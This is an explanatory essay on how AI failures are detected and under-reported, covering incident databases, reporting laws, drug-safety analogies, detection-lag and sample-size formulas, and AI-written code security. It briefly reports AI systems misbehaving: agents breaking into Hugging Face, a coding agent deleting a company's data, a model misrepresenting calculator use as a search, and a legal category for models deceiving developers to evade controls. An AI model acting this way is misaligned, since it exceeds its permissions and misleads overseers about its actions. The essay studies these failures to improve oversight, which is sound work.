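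An entry in either database is evidence that a kind of failure happens, and the reports behind it often explain how. But we can't calculate a failure rate from the entries, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unpublished or how often people used the same system without trouble. A category may have few entries because those failures are rare, or just because journalists seldom find them newsworthy.

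### Which harms dominate the records

Studies of the databases disagree about the leading harm, mostly because they sort different sets of cases into different categories. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, randomly sampled 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database and linked 89 to AI errors, malfunctions or bias, more than to any other cause. Rao and colleagues had a language model sort all 869 incidents by type of harm. Discrimination and toxic content made up 27 per cent, system failures and limitations 24 per cent, malicious use 22 per cent, misinformation 13 per cent, and privacy and security 8 per cent.

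The record for generative AI differs in that much of it concerns malicious use. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 incidents from two databases and found malicious use in 198, often involving deepfakes. Only 56 involved hallucination, where a model presents something false as fact. A deepfake used for fraud has usually worked as its maker intended, so a large part of the generative AI record isn't about failures in the sense used here.

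Only three of the 499 incidents involved computer code, so Li and colleagues merged code with text. Yet programming is one of the most common uses of language models. Either generated code rarely harms anyone, or the harm is rarely reported as an AI failure. The incident databases can't be used to tell which, but the second explanation must partly account for the low count. Reporters rarely cover a security hole until someone exploits it, and then they write about the attacker rather than the AI that generated the code.

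All three studies acknowledge gaps in their source. Hoffmann expects attention-grabbing events to be over-represented. Li and colleagues add that companies have little incentive to publicise problems they find in their own testing, and that employees hide their unauthorised use of AI. Harm that builds up without any single event, such as pupils learning less because they rely on chatbots, is seldom recorded. When reports did not establish whether anyone had been harmed, Li and colleagues assumed that someone had, as with a chatbot that convinced its user to have a dog put down. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tests how well language models can sort these reports. Better sorting would make trends easier to follow but would not add unreported cases.

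Silent failures are recorded when somebody checks for them. Atherton's list of incidents for mid-2026 includes Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones, which reportedly underestimated the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. People whose phones stayed quiet could not tell whether the system had misjudged the earthquake or had never covered them. The database added the case more than three years after the earthquake.

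### What companies have to report

A legal duty to report could bring failures to regulators without press coverage. By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted such a duty specifically for general-purpose AI (Wei and Heim, 2026, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

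Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They must tell national authorities about any serious incident. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
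- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so no later than 15 days after it, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The European Commission published draft guidance on these rules in September 2025, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

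Companies will not have to follow most of this for some time. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover. Systems in the first group that are on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them after that date, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool that has rejected good candidates unnoticed since 2025 could therefore remain exempt from Article 73 indefinitely.

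The makers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered that incident but may not cover future ones. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

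California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers much rarer events. Developers of frontier models, those trained with the most computing power, must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law lists four types of incident. Two involve a death or injury, either after a model's weights are stolen or tampered with or after a loss of control over the model. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The last is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This last type doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, but the developer does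 have to discover the deception.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the law. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect on the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

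A harm that nobody has recognised cannot trigger a report under any of these laws. Suppose Article 73 covered the software that left chest tightness out of a patient's summary. The second doctor knows about the heart attack, but it is reportable only if the software contributed to it, and nobody knows that it did. The Act requires less certainty when someone dies, but somebody must still suspect that the system was the cause.

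Even when someone recognises a failure, they often have no duty to report it. PocketOS's founder knew within minutes that a coding agent had deleted the company's data. The deletion would probably have fallen outside all these reporting duties, because nobody was injured, the damage was far below California's threshold, and coding agents are not on the EU's high-risk list. It became public because the founder posted about it.

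Duties to look for failures are more promising, because they apply before anyone suspects a problem. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. The delay to the high-risk rules also affects this duty. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Illinois will also require audits.

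The details of these duties will determine what they uncover. Tracking response times and complaints would not reveal the missing symptom, but comparing summaries with recordings could. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own procedures will learn little about whether its model's answers were right.

### What drug safety suggests about reporting rates

Medicine provides the best available benchmark. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies used intensive data collection to find adverse reactions, which allowed a comparison with the number reported to spontaneous reporting systems, which rely on doctors and others to send in reports. The median under-reporting rate was 94 per cent. The middle half of the results ran from 82 to 98 per cent, so the systems typically received between 2 and 18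 of every 100 reactions.

In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 80 per cent for serious drug reactions, in the studies that separated them out, and 95 per cent for all reactions. In hospitals, the rate for serious reactions was still 95 per cent. Studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs had a median of 85 per cent.

The wide range is as important as the median, since the studies used very different methods and settings. They are also all at least 20 years old, and online forms and reports from patients have become more common since then. The 6 per cent could still be too high, because the studies could only count reactions that an intensive search turned up, and some drug harms look too much like ordinary illness to be found that way. It also already includes several kinds of loss, including reactions that doctors never recognised as side effects and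 reactions they recognised but didn't report. Multiplying it by a further allowance for failures that nobody noticed would therefore count some losses twice.

Doctors are trained to recognise side effects and have a form to fill in and an official body to send it to, yet most reactions still went unreported. The 94 per cent figure does not carry over to AI, but people who run into AI failures usually have much less help with reporting them. Wei and Heim note that some model developers have no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms don't always capture what happened. Unlike drug makers, AI companies can log what their systems produced and search the logs without waiting for anyone to complain.

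### When people report and nobody believes them

Reports can also reach the right organisation and achieve nothing. In 1999 the UK Post Office began installing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that didn't use AI, in its branches. Many of the sub-postmasters who ran the branches rang the helpline about shortfalls in Horizon that they couldn't explain. The Post Office held sub-postmasters liable for the shortfalls. Some paid from their savings, and courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

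These victims had noticed the harm, and many had correctly blamed the software and reported it. But the record of how much money a branch should have held came from the system in dispute, so they had nothing to check it against that anyone else would accept. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu held most of the evidence. Sub-postmasters have also said the helpline told them that nobody else was having the problem, which made it harder to see a pattern.

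Fujitsu and the Post Office knew more than they disclosed. At a meeting in 2010, their staff discussed a bug that had caused discrepancies in dozens of branches. The notes include a warning that publicity could affect legal cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's data.

The trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, but the High Court did not rule that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls until December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*. In 2024, Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds of convictions. An incident database could have listed Horizon in 2009, ten years before the ruling, but the sub-postmasters would still have needed someone with power to act on the entry.

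Somebody disputing an AI system's output could be in a weaker position because the same request may produce a different answer the next time. They may then be unable to demonstrate the fault. Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing the faults in Claude Code, even with full access to the system. Good logs would help if the person harmed could get them.

It also matters who receives the reports. The Post Office took the complaints, investigated the branches and brought many of the prosecutions. Wei and Heim describe a different arrangement in American aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, handed its voluntary safety reporting system to NASA, which has no power over the airlines and can guarantee anonymity. They argue that a single system rarely works well for both learning and punishment, because people who expect a fine are less likely to report. Similarly,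 a nurse who distrusts a hospital's triage software needs someone to report it to other than the vendor and the manager who bought it.

### A worked funnel

The table below estimates how many of 100,000 failures that each harmed someone would reach an incident database. The range for noticing comes from the earlier estimate that users object to between a tenth and a half of a chatbot's failures, which applies here only if people notice harmful failures about as often as they object to failures in general. All the other rates are illustrative assumptions. The number after each rate is how many failures remain.

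| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 10% → 10,000 | 20% → 20,000 | 50% → 50,000 |
| They connect it to the AI system | 20% → 2,000 | 50% → 10,000 | 80% → 40,000 |
| They report it to a company, regulator, court or journalist | 5% → 100 | 20% → 2,000 | 50% → 20,000 |
| Someone publishes an account of it | 1% → 1 | 5% → 100 | 20% → 4,000 |
| An editor adds it to a database | 25% → 0.25 | 50% → 50 | 80% → 3,200 |

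In the middle case, the database records one harm in 2,000. The first three steps can be compared with the drug studies, which also measured losses up to the point of a report. In the middle case 2 per cent of harms get through these steps, and in the high case 20 per cent do, close to the 2 to 18 per cent that Hazell and Shakir found. In the low case only 0.1 per cent get through, which would make AI reporting far worse than drug reporting. That is possible, because few people have a form for reporting AI harms. There is no comparable data for checking the last two steps.

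The results differ by a factor of almost 13,000, so a funnel like this can't reliably estimate the true number of harms from the number in a database. If Hoffmann's share still holds, about 800 of the AI Incident Database's 1,828 incidents involve AI failures. Dividing 800 by the overall rates would give 25,000 harms in the high case, 1.6 million in the middle case and 320 million in the low case.

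An average rate also hides differences between types of failure. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 harms are observable, each with a one in ten chance of entering the database, and the other 99,000 are silent, each with a one in 100,000 chance. The database would gain about 100 observable harms and one silent one. Anyone who treated it as representative would conclude that about 99 per cent of harms were observable, when the true share was 1 per cent.

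As with complaints, a single record may be enough to expose a fault that harms many people. If *p* is the chance that any one harm is recorded, and a fault harms *n* people independently, the chance of at least one record is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For a fault that harms 10,000 people, this is more than 99 per cent with the middle rates and about 2.5 per cent with the low rates, if each victim has some chance of recognising the harm.

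## Calculate how long a failure could run before complaints or statistics reveal it

Even a fault that somebody is almost certain to report can run for months first, and it harms more people each day. If use and error rates stay roughly constant,

people harmed = uses per day × harm rate × (detection lag + repair time)

The harm rate is the share of uses that hurt someone. The repair time runs from when someone able to act recognises the failure until the last harmful use, so it includes diagnosis and arguments as well as the fix.

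Suppose a service has 2 million uses a day and one use in 10,000 harms someone, so the fault harms 200 people a day. If the operator recognises the fault after three days and fixes it on the fourth, the fault harms 800 people. If recognition takes 180 days and the repair takes ten, it harms 38,000. In the second case, an instant repair would have spared only 2,000 people, while recognising the fault after three days would have spared 35,400.

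These totals are rough. The same fault may harm a regular user several times, so the formula counts harms rather than people harmed. If a product is growing fast, most of the harm comes near the end of the lag. An operator usually knows the number of uses and can reasonably guess the repair time, but the detection lag could be anything from an hour to several years, so estimating it deserves most of the effort.

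### Faults too rare for testing to find

A fault that occurs once in a million uses has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, so testers who miss it may have done nothing wrong except run too few tests. In a service with 100 million uses a day, the same fault occurs about 100 times a day.

The *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a set of tests finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 30,000 failures a day in a system used 100 million times a day. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes 3 million tests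 without a failure.

The rule holds only if the tests resemble real use and the grader recognises every failure. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. A grader who checks summaries of medical visits without hearing the visits would catch almost no missing symptoms, so even a million clean results would be almost no evidence that the summaries are complete.

OpenAI has made its tests more realistic by replaying recent ChatGPT conversations and having a new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the resulting forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*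 (2026). The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7, mostly because the simulation didn't reproduce real conditions closely enough.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a failure at that rate would occur 500 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

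Researchers have also tried to forecast failures that their tests never produced. A model's answers vary, so a request that it refused once may still have a one in a thousand chance of getting a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated this chance for every request in a test set and looked at the ten highest values. On a suitable scale, the highest values rise in a roughly straight line as the number of requests grows, so the researchers extended the line to forecast the risk for a much larger set. They used 900 requests for instructions on making dangerous substances to forecast the risk from 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time.

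With a forecast that accurate, a developer could judge whether a problem is likely to occur daily or almost never. But 100 million uses is ten thousand times as many as 10,000 tests, and Jones and colleagues did not try forecasting beyond a thousandfold increase. They also assumed that people would keep sending the same kinds of request after release.

Another approach makes the failure more common and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them on a single try, but to 74 per cent at least once in 10,000 tries. To avoid needing so many tries, they altered the model's internal activations so that it misbehaved more often, then sampled answers from the altered version. The estimated rate for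 the original model is the average, over all sampled answers *x*, of

*h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

Here *h*(*x*) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not, *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and *q*(*x*) is the altered model's. If the altered model is a thousand times likelier to give some harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as a thousandth of one. With this correction, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. But innocent rewording of a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

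*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rate of rare behaviour in stages. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and so on, the rate after four stages is one in 10,000. Each stage needs only a modest number of samples. The prompts are artificial strings of words, so Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

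Jones and colleagues, Angell and colleagues, and Eshra and colleagues all had to name a failure in advance and have an automatic way to recognise it. The staged method also needs a failure that varies in degree, such as excessive length. OpenAI's replays can reveal failures that nobody has named, because software searches the new model's replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. According to Williams and colleagues, that search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But the search will miss a fault too rare to occur in the replayed conversations, and the first evidence of it may be a complaint.

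### When complaints are enough

Suppose that each of the 100 daily occurrences of the one-in-a-million fault harms someone, and that 1 in 100 victims complains. The company then gets one extra complaint a day. If it routinely gets 5,000 complaints a day, and people complain independently, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average, or about 71. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average would go off at about 212 extra complaints, so the fault would have to harm about 21,200 people in a day to trigger it.

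Adding up complaints over a longer period helps, but slowly. If the company routinely gets *B* complaints a day and the fault adds *s*, then after *T* days the fault has added *sT* while the standard deviation has grown to √(*BT*). The excess reaches three standard deviations when

*T* = 9*B* / *s*<sup>2</sup>

| Extra complaints a day | Days to detect among 5,000 routine complaints a day | Days to detect among 50 a day |
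|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45,000 (about 123 years) | 450 |
| 10 | 450 | 5 |
| 50 | 18 | 1 |
| 212 | 1 | 1 |

Because *s* is squared, doubling the share of victims who complain cuts the lag by three quarters. Sorting complaints by kind also shortens the lag a great deal, since the fault then has to stand out only among similar complaints. But each additional category adds another chance of a false alarm. A Poisson count of this size will, by chance, be more than three standard deviations above its mean on about one day in 740, so a company watching 100 such categories would get a false alarm roughly once a week.

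If the error is unmistakable, one complaint is enough to reveal the failure. Suppose the fault sends a customer somebody else's bank statement. The company should not normally receive any complaints of that kind, so it does not need to wait for an unusual number of them. If they average one a day, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one arrives within three days. The detection lag then depends mostly on how soon an employee reads the complaint and passes it to someone who can act.

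A low reporting rate therefore matters much less when the harm is distinctive. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a severe reaction, usually to a drug, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Doctors and others reported only 4 per cent of 674 Canadian cases over six years to the national monitoring programme, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. Those roughly 27 reports would still be plenty to raise suspicion if they all named the same new drug, whereas 27 extra reports of headaches probably would not.

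Complaint counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts because people don't complain independently and the number of users changes with weekends, holidays and product launches. A single outage or popular post can prompt thousands of people to write in at once. Drug regulators have the same problem. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* describes how lawyers filed many more reports about the painkiller rofecoxib after a trial linked it to heart attacks, while the number from doctors stayed constant. *Post-marketing safety concerns with pirfenidone and nintedanib* warns that media coverage can inflate reports of some side effects while rare, severe ones go unrecorded.

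Even a modest variation of 5 per cent in the underlying level of complaints, or 250 a day, raises the standard deviation from 71 to √(5,000 + 250<sup>2</sup>), or about 260. Triggering the alarm then takes about 780 extra complaints, and so 78,000 victims, in a day. If a swing lasts for weeks, as it can after a price rise, adding up complaints over more days doesn't average it out. The times in the table are therefore minimums, and it is unsurprising that Anthropic had difficulty separating complaints about Claude Code from normal variation.

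### When outcome statistics are enough

Hospitals, banks and courts count deaths, defaults and convictions whether or not anyone blames an AI system for them. Such statistics can reveal a harm that no victim has attributed to anything. How many people the comparison needs depends on how common the outcome was beforehand and how much the fault changes it. To compare two equal groups with outcome rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of people needed in each is about

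*n* = 7.84 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

The 7.84 comes from the conventional choices of a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when the rates are the same and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference when it is real.

| Change in the outcome rate | People needed in each group | Extra people harmed in the affected group |
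|---|---|---|
| From 2.0% to 2.2% | 80,600 | 161 |
| From 1 in 50,000 to 20 in 50,000 | 22,800 | 9 |
| From 1 in 50,000 to 1.1 in 50,000 | 82 million | 165 |

The approximation is rough for the middle row because it has so few cases, but the differences between rows are far too large for that to matter. A twentyfold rise in a very rare outcome becomes apparent after about nine extra victims, while a 10% rise in a common outcome becomes apparent only after 161. A 10% rise in a very rare outcome is practically undetectable, though it also harms very few people.

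Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, caused a large rise in a rare outcome. Many of the babies had severely shortened arms or legs. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, found this type of malformation in 0.17 per cent of newborns in Hamburg, while other malformations had not increased. According to an August 1962 newspaper story on Papers Past, *Every 200th German Baby "Deformed By..."*, Lenz told reporters that about one baby in 50,000 had such deformities before the drug. The Hamburg rate was about 85 times that. The same story gives a national rate of one in 200 for 1961, three times the Hamburg figure, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. But with a baseline of one in 50,000, even three or more cases in 10,000 births would happen by chance only about once in 870 times.

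Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, writes that companies sold the drug in 46 countries from the late 1950s, and that people at first missed or denied its connection to early reports of birth defects. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* credits "alert practitioners" with detecting the defects promptly. That is fair if we count from 1960, when two German doctors described the new type of malformation, but less so if we count from the drug's launch.

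Much of the remaining delay came from tracing the harm to the drug. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* recounts how Lenz, a paediatrician, went door to door interviewing families, many of whom did not mention the drug. One mother at first could not remember taking it, because she had swallowed only a pill or two around the time of her father's funeral. On 11 and 12 November 1961, two families in a row named it. Lenz telephoned the manufacturer on 15 November and warned a medical conference that each month's delay would harm dozens more babies. The harm had taken about four years to detect, and the drug was off the market in Germany about two weeks later, by the end of the month.

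Injuries continued to appear after the repair. Scientific American interviewed an American woman who was born with shortened arms in May 1962 because her mother had taken a single pill around October 1961. The number of visible injuries on the day of a repair can therefore be far lower than the number of people already harmed.

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, increased the risk of heart attack. Heart attacks were already common among its users, many of whom were elderly people with arthritis. Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007), in *The Tell-Tale Heart*, point out that a doctor would have been very unlikely to link a patient's heart attack to the drug and report it. More than 80 million people took rofecoxib between its launch in May 1999 and its withdrawal in September 2004.

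In 2000, a trial had found heart attacks in 0.5 per cent of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. By the formula, about 2,900 people in each group are enough to show a difference that large. But *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* recounts that people could attribute the result to naproxen protecting the heart, because nobody in the trial took a placebo. Rofecoxib's label carried a warning from April 2002, but the manufacturer withdrew the drug only after a placebo-controlled trial confirmed the danger.

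Medical records could probably have shortened the lag. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, used British patients' records to work out when the danger would first have shown up. They studied 3,218 users who had suffered a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure. They found a signal after three years when they compared these patients with similar users who had not, and after two years when they compared each patient's last three months with their earlier months. The second method was faster because it removed lasting differences between people, such as smoking or family history.

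These results benefit from hindsight, since the researchers knew which drug and illnesses to examine. A regulator checking 1,000 drug-illness combinations at the usual 5 per cent threshold would get about 50 false alarms, so it would need a stricter threshold and more data. Moslemzadeh and colleagues also suggest that the drug may have caused 1.3 million extra cases worldwide. They calculated this by applying the excess from one long trial to all 80 million users. The true number is probably much lower, because many people took the drug only briefly.

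Brownstein and colleagues tested an even simpler alarm that used no information about who had taken rofecoxib. They added up how far monthly heart-attack admissions at two Boston hospitals exceeded the earlier average, so that a small but persistent excess would accumulate. They set the threshold to give one false alarm every 50 months. The total crossed that threshold in January 2000, eight months after the drug's launch, and the excess disappeared within a month of its withdrawal. Admissions were 18.5 per cent higher while the drug was on sale.

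That rise is probably too large for the drug to explain alone. In the peak year, Americans filled about 52 million prescriptions for rofecoxib and celecoxib, a similar painkiller, enough to supply about four million people at a time if each prescription lasted a month. Even if those people had five times the average risk of a heart attack and the drugs doubled that risk, national heart attacks would have risen by less than 10 per cent. Brownstein and colleagues checked that three other diagnoses had not risen and fallen in the same way, which makes a general change at the hospitals a less likely explanation. Still, in January 2000 a regulator could have learned from the alarm only that heart attacks were rising. Celecoxib had gone on sale a year earlier, and the monthly totals could not have been used to separate the two drugs' effects.

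### Keep a comparison group

An AI company can create the same problem by giving an update to everyone on the same day. It can then compare users only with themselves before the update, and anything else that changed around the same time could explain a difference. Such changes can be large. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this.

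Thalidomide was sold in some countries but not in their neighbours, which made an unplanned comparison possible. West Germany had thousands of affected babies and East Germany had none, while Canada had over 150 and the United States almost none, according to a history from Sydney University Press. East Germany had not sold the drug, and the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved it. Ordinary differences between neighbouring countries could not have produced such large gaps, but they would hide a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent.

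A company can get a much better comparison by releasing an update in stages and choosing at random who gets it first. A holiday, a news story or a flu outbreak then affects both groups about equally. If a tenth of users get the new version, the company needs about 46,000 people on it and nine times as many on the old one to detect a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent. By then the update would have harmed about 93 extra people. If all 464,000 had received it at once, it would have harmed about 930 over the same period, and the company would have had no comparison group. Staggering also reduces the uses per day in the exposure formula, so even a fault that the comparison misses does less damage in the meantime.

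The company has to record which version each person used and be able to find out what happened to them. A chatbot's operator can easily count repeated questions but will rarely learn that a user followed bad advice and lost money. The comparison must also last as long as the harm takes to appear. If a missed symptom leads to a heart attack four months later, a two-week staged release will end too early to detect it. The company could keep a small random group on the old version for a year, but those people would miss any improvements.

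Comparing two versions of an AI tool cannot reveal a fault they share. If both versions of a medical summary tool leave out symptoms, for example, finding the fault requires a comparison with patients whose doctors write their own notes. Clinics that adopt the tool first may be richer or have healthier patients, which would skew the comparison, so a health service that plans to introduce it everywhere could randomize the order in which clinics get it. This comparison is possible only until the last clinic has the tool.

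## Find wrong code and damaged records before they are relied on

People store code, medical notes and edited documents and act on them later. A mistake in one of them usually does no harm until somebody runs the code, treats the patient or pays the invoice, so someone could still find it before then. Mistakes are usually easier to find in code, which a programmer can test, than in a summary of last month's medical visit.

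### When an error in code appears

Suppose a company asks an AI model to write the web page where customers download their invoices. The code could contain errors that appear at very different times.

| When the fault appears | Example | Who or what finds it |
|---|---|---|
| At compilation | A bracket is missing | The compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run |
| In tests | The page adds sales tax twice | A test that compares the total with a known invoice |
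| In use | The page freezes for customers with more than 1,000 invoices | Those customers |
| Under attack | Any customer can open any other customer's invoice | Somebody who tries it |
| Never | The same flaw, on a page the company closes before anyone tries it | Nobody |

The flaw that appears under attack can come from leaving out a single check:

```
def get_invoice(user, number):
    if not user.logged_in:
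        return "Please log in"
    return invoices[number]
```

A programmer writes two tests for code that shows customers their invoices. In one, a customer logs in, requests her own invoice and gets it. In the other, a visitor who hasn't logged in is asked to log in. Both tests pass, but the code never checks that the invoice belongs to the person requesting it, so a customer can read a stranger's invoice by changing the invoice number in the web address. Security engineers call this flaw broken access control. A third test, in which one customer requests another's invoice, would have found it.

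The first two tests check that the page does what its users want. To find security flaws, someone has to check that it does nothing else, and nobody can list everything else it might do. Users won't report the flaw either, because the page works for them. Programmers object to a chatbot's mistakes more often than most users do, but that helps little with mistakes that don't affect their work. If the same model writes both the code and the tests, it may overlook the same case in both.

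### How often AI-written code has security flaws

Published rates of security flaws in AI-generated code range from about 12 to 62 per cent. Much of the spread comes from the tasks researchers set and how they looked for flaws. In 2022, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, on tasks where dangerous mistakes are easy to make. About 40 per cent of the resulting programs were vulnerable, as *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) recounts. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) collects several other results. One study found flaws in about 27 per cent of Copilot's code. Another tested three assistants and found flaws in nearly 30 per cent of Python snippets and 25 per cent of JavaScript snippets. A third found that at least 62 per cent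 of the C code from nine models was vulnerable. C requires programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves, which allows kinds of error that Python mostly prevents.

The best-known figure from 2025 comes from Wessling, of the security company Veracode, who gave more than 100 models 80 short coding tasks, each with a secure and an insecure solution. The code failed the security test 45 per cent of the time, and newer and larger models did no better, according to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026). The models usually avoided SQL injection, in which text typed by a visitor runs as a database command, but they usually failed to prevent cross-site scripting, in which such text runs as code in another visitor's browser.

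Veracode chose tasks with a known trap, so 45 per cent is not the share of all AI-written code that is insecure. Schreiber and Tippe (2025) came closer to measuring that share in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. They ran an automated scanner over 7,703 files in public GitHub repositories that credited an AI tool, usually ChatGPT, and found at least one recognised type of weakness in 12.1 per cent of them. This figure could easily be too low. A scanner matches code against known patterns, and it would probably pass the invoice page because it cannot determine who is entitled to which invoice. Programmers may also have corrected some of the files before publishing them. Files that openly credit ChatGPT may not resemble the much larger amount of AI-written code that does not credit a tool.

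Both results are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they are poor guides to what the current ones produce.

### Whether people would have written safer code

A flaw rate is evidence of added harm only if people would have made fewer mistakes. Most of these studies cannot determine whether that is true. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a review of the research, notes that benchmark studies typically have no matching human-written code and that direct comparisons are still narrow.

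*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), one of the larger studies, compared Python and Java code written by people with code from ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen. The human code was the most secure on every measure. In Python, the models made about as many different kinds of mistake as people did (45 for people, ChatGPT and Qwen, and 43 for DeepSeek-Coder), but they made them more often. Repeated mistakes are easier for defenders to scan for, but they also let attackers try the same attack on many programs.

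Experiments comparing people who code with and without an assistant have had less consistent results. Perry and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, found that people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Sandoval and colleagues (2023), in *Lost at C*, had students write a small program in C and found that an assistant raised the rate of critical security bugs by no more than 10 per cent. Both studies used assistants that are now several generations old.

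*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that AI had introduced a smaller share of vulnerabilities than people in every programming language studied. Those shares depend on how much code each wrote, so AI could still have a higher vulnerability rate. For example, if AI wrote a tenth of the code and introduced a fifth of the vulnerabilities, its rate would be more than twice people's. The paper's score for AI's overall effect is also confusing. It subtracts the share of vulnerabilities AI fixed from the share it introduced. The result is positive in every language, which means AI introduced a larger share than it fixed, yet the paper interprets the score as good news.

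If I had to bet based on these comparisons, I would favour the human baseline for models up to 2025 and leave the question open for newer ones.

Coding agents can increase harm even if the flaw rate stays the same. An engineer who uses them to produce five times as much code also produces five times as many flaws, and more of those flaws will go uncaught unless reviewers keep up.

### Trace published vulnerabilities back to AI

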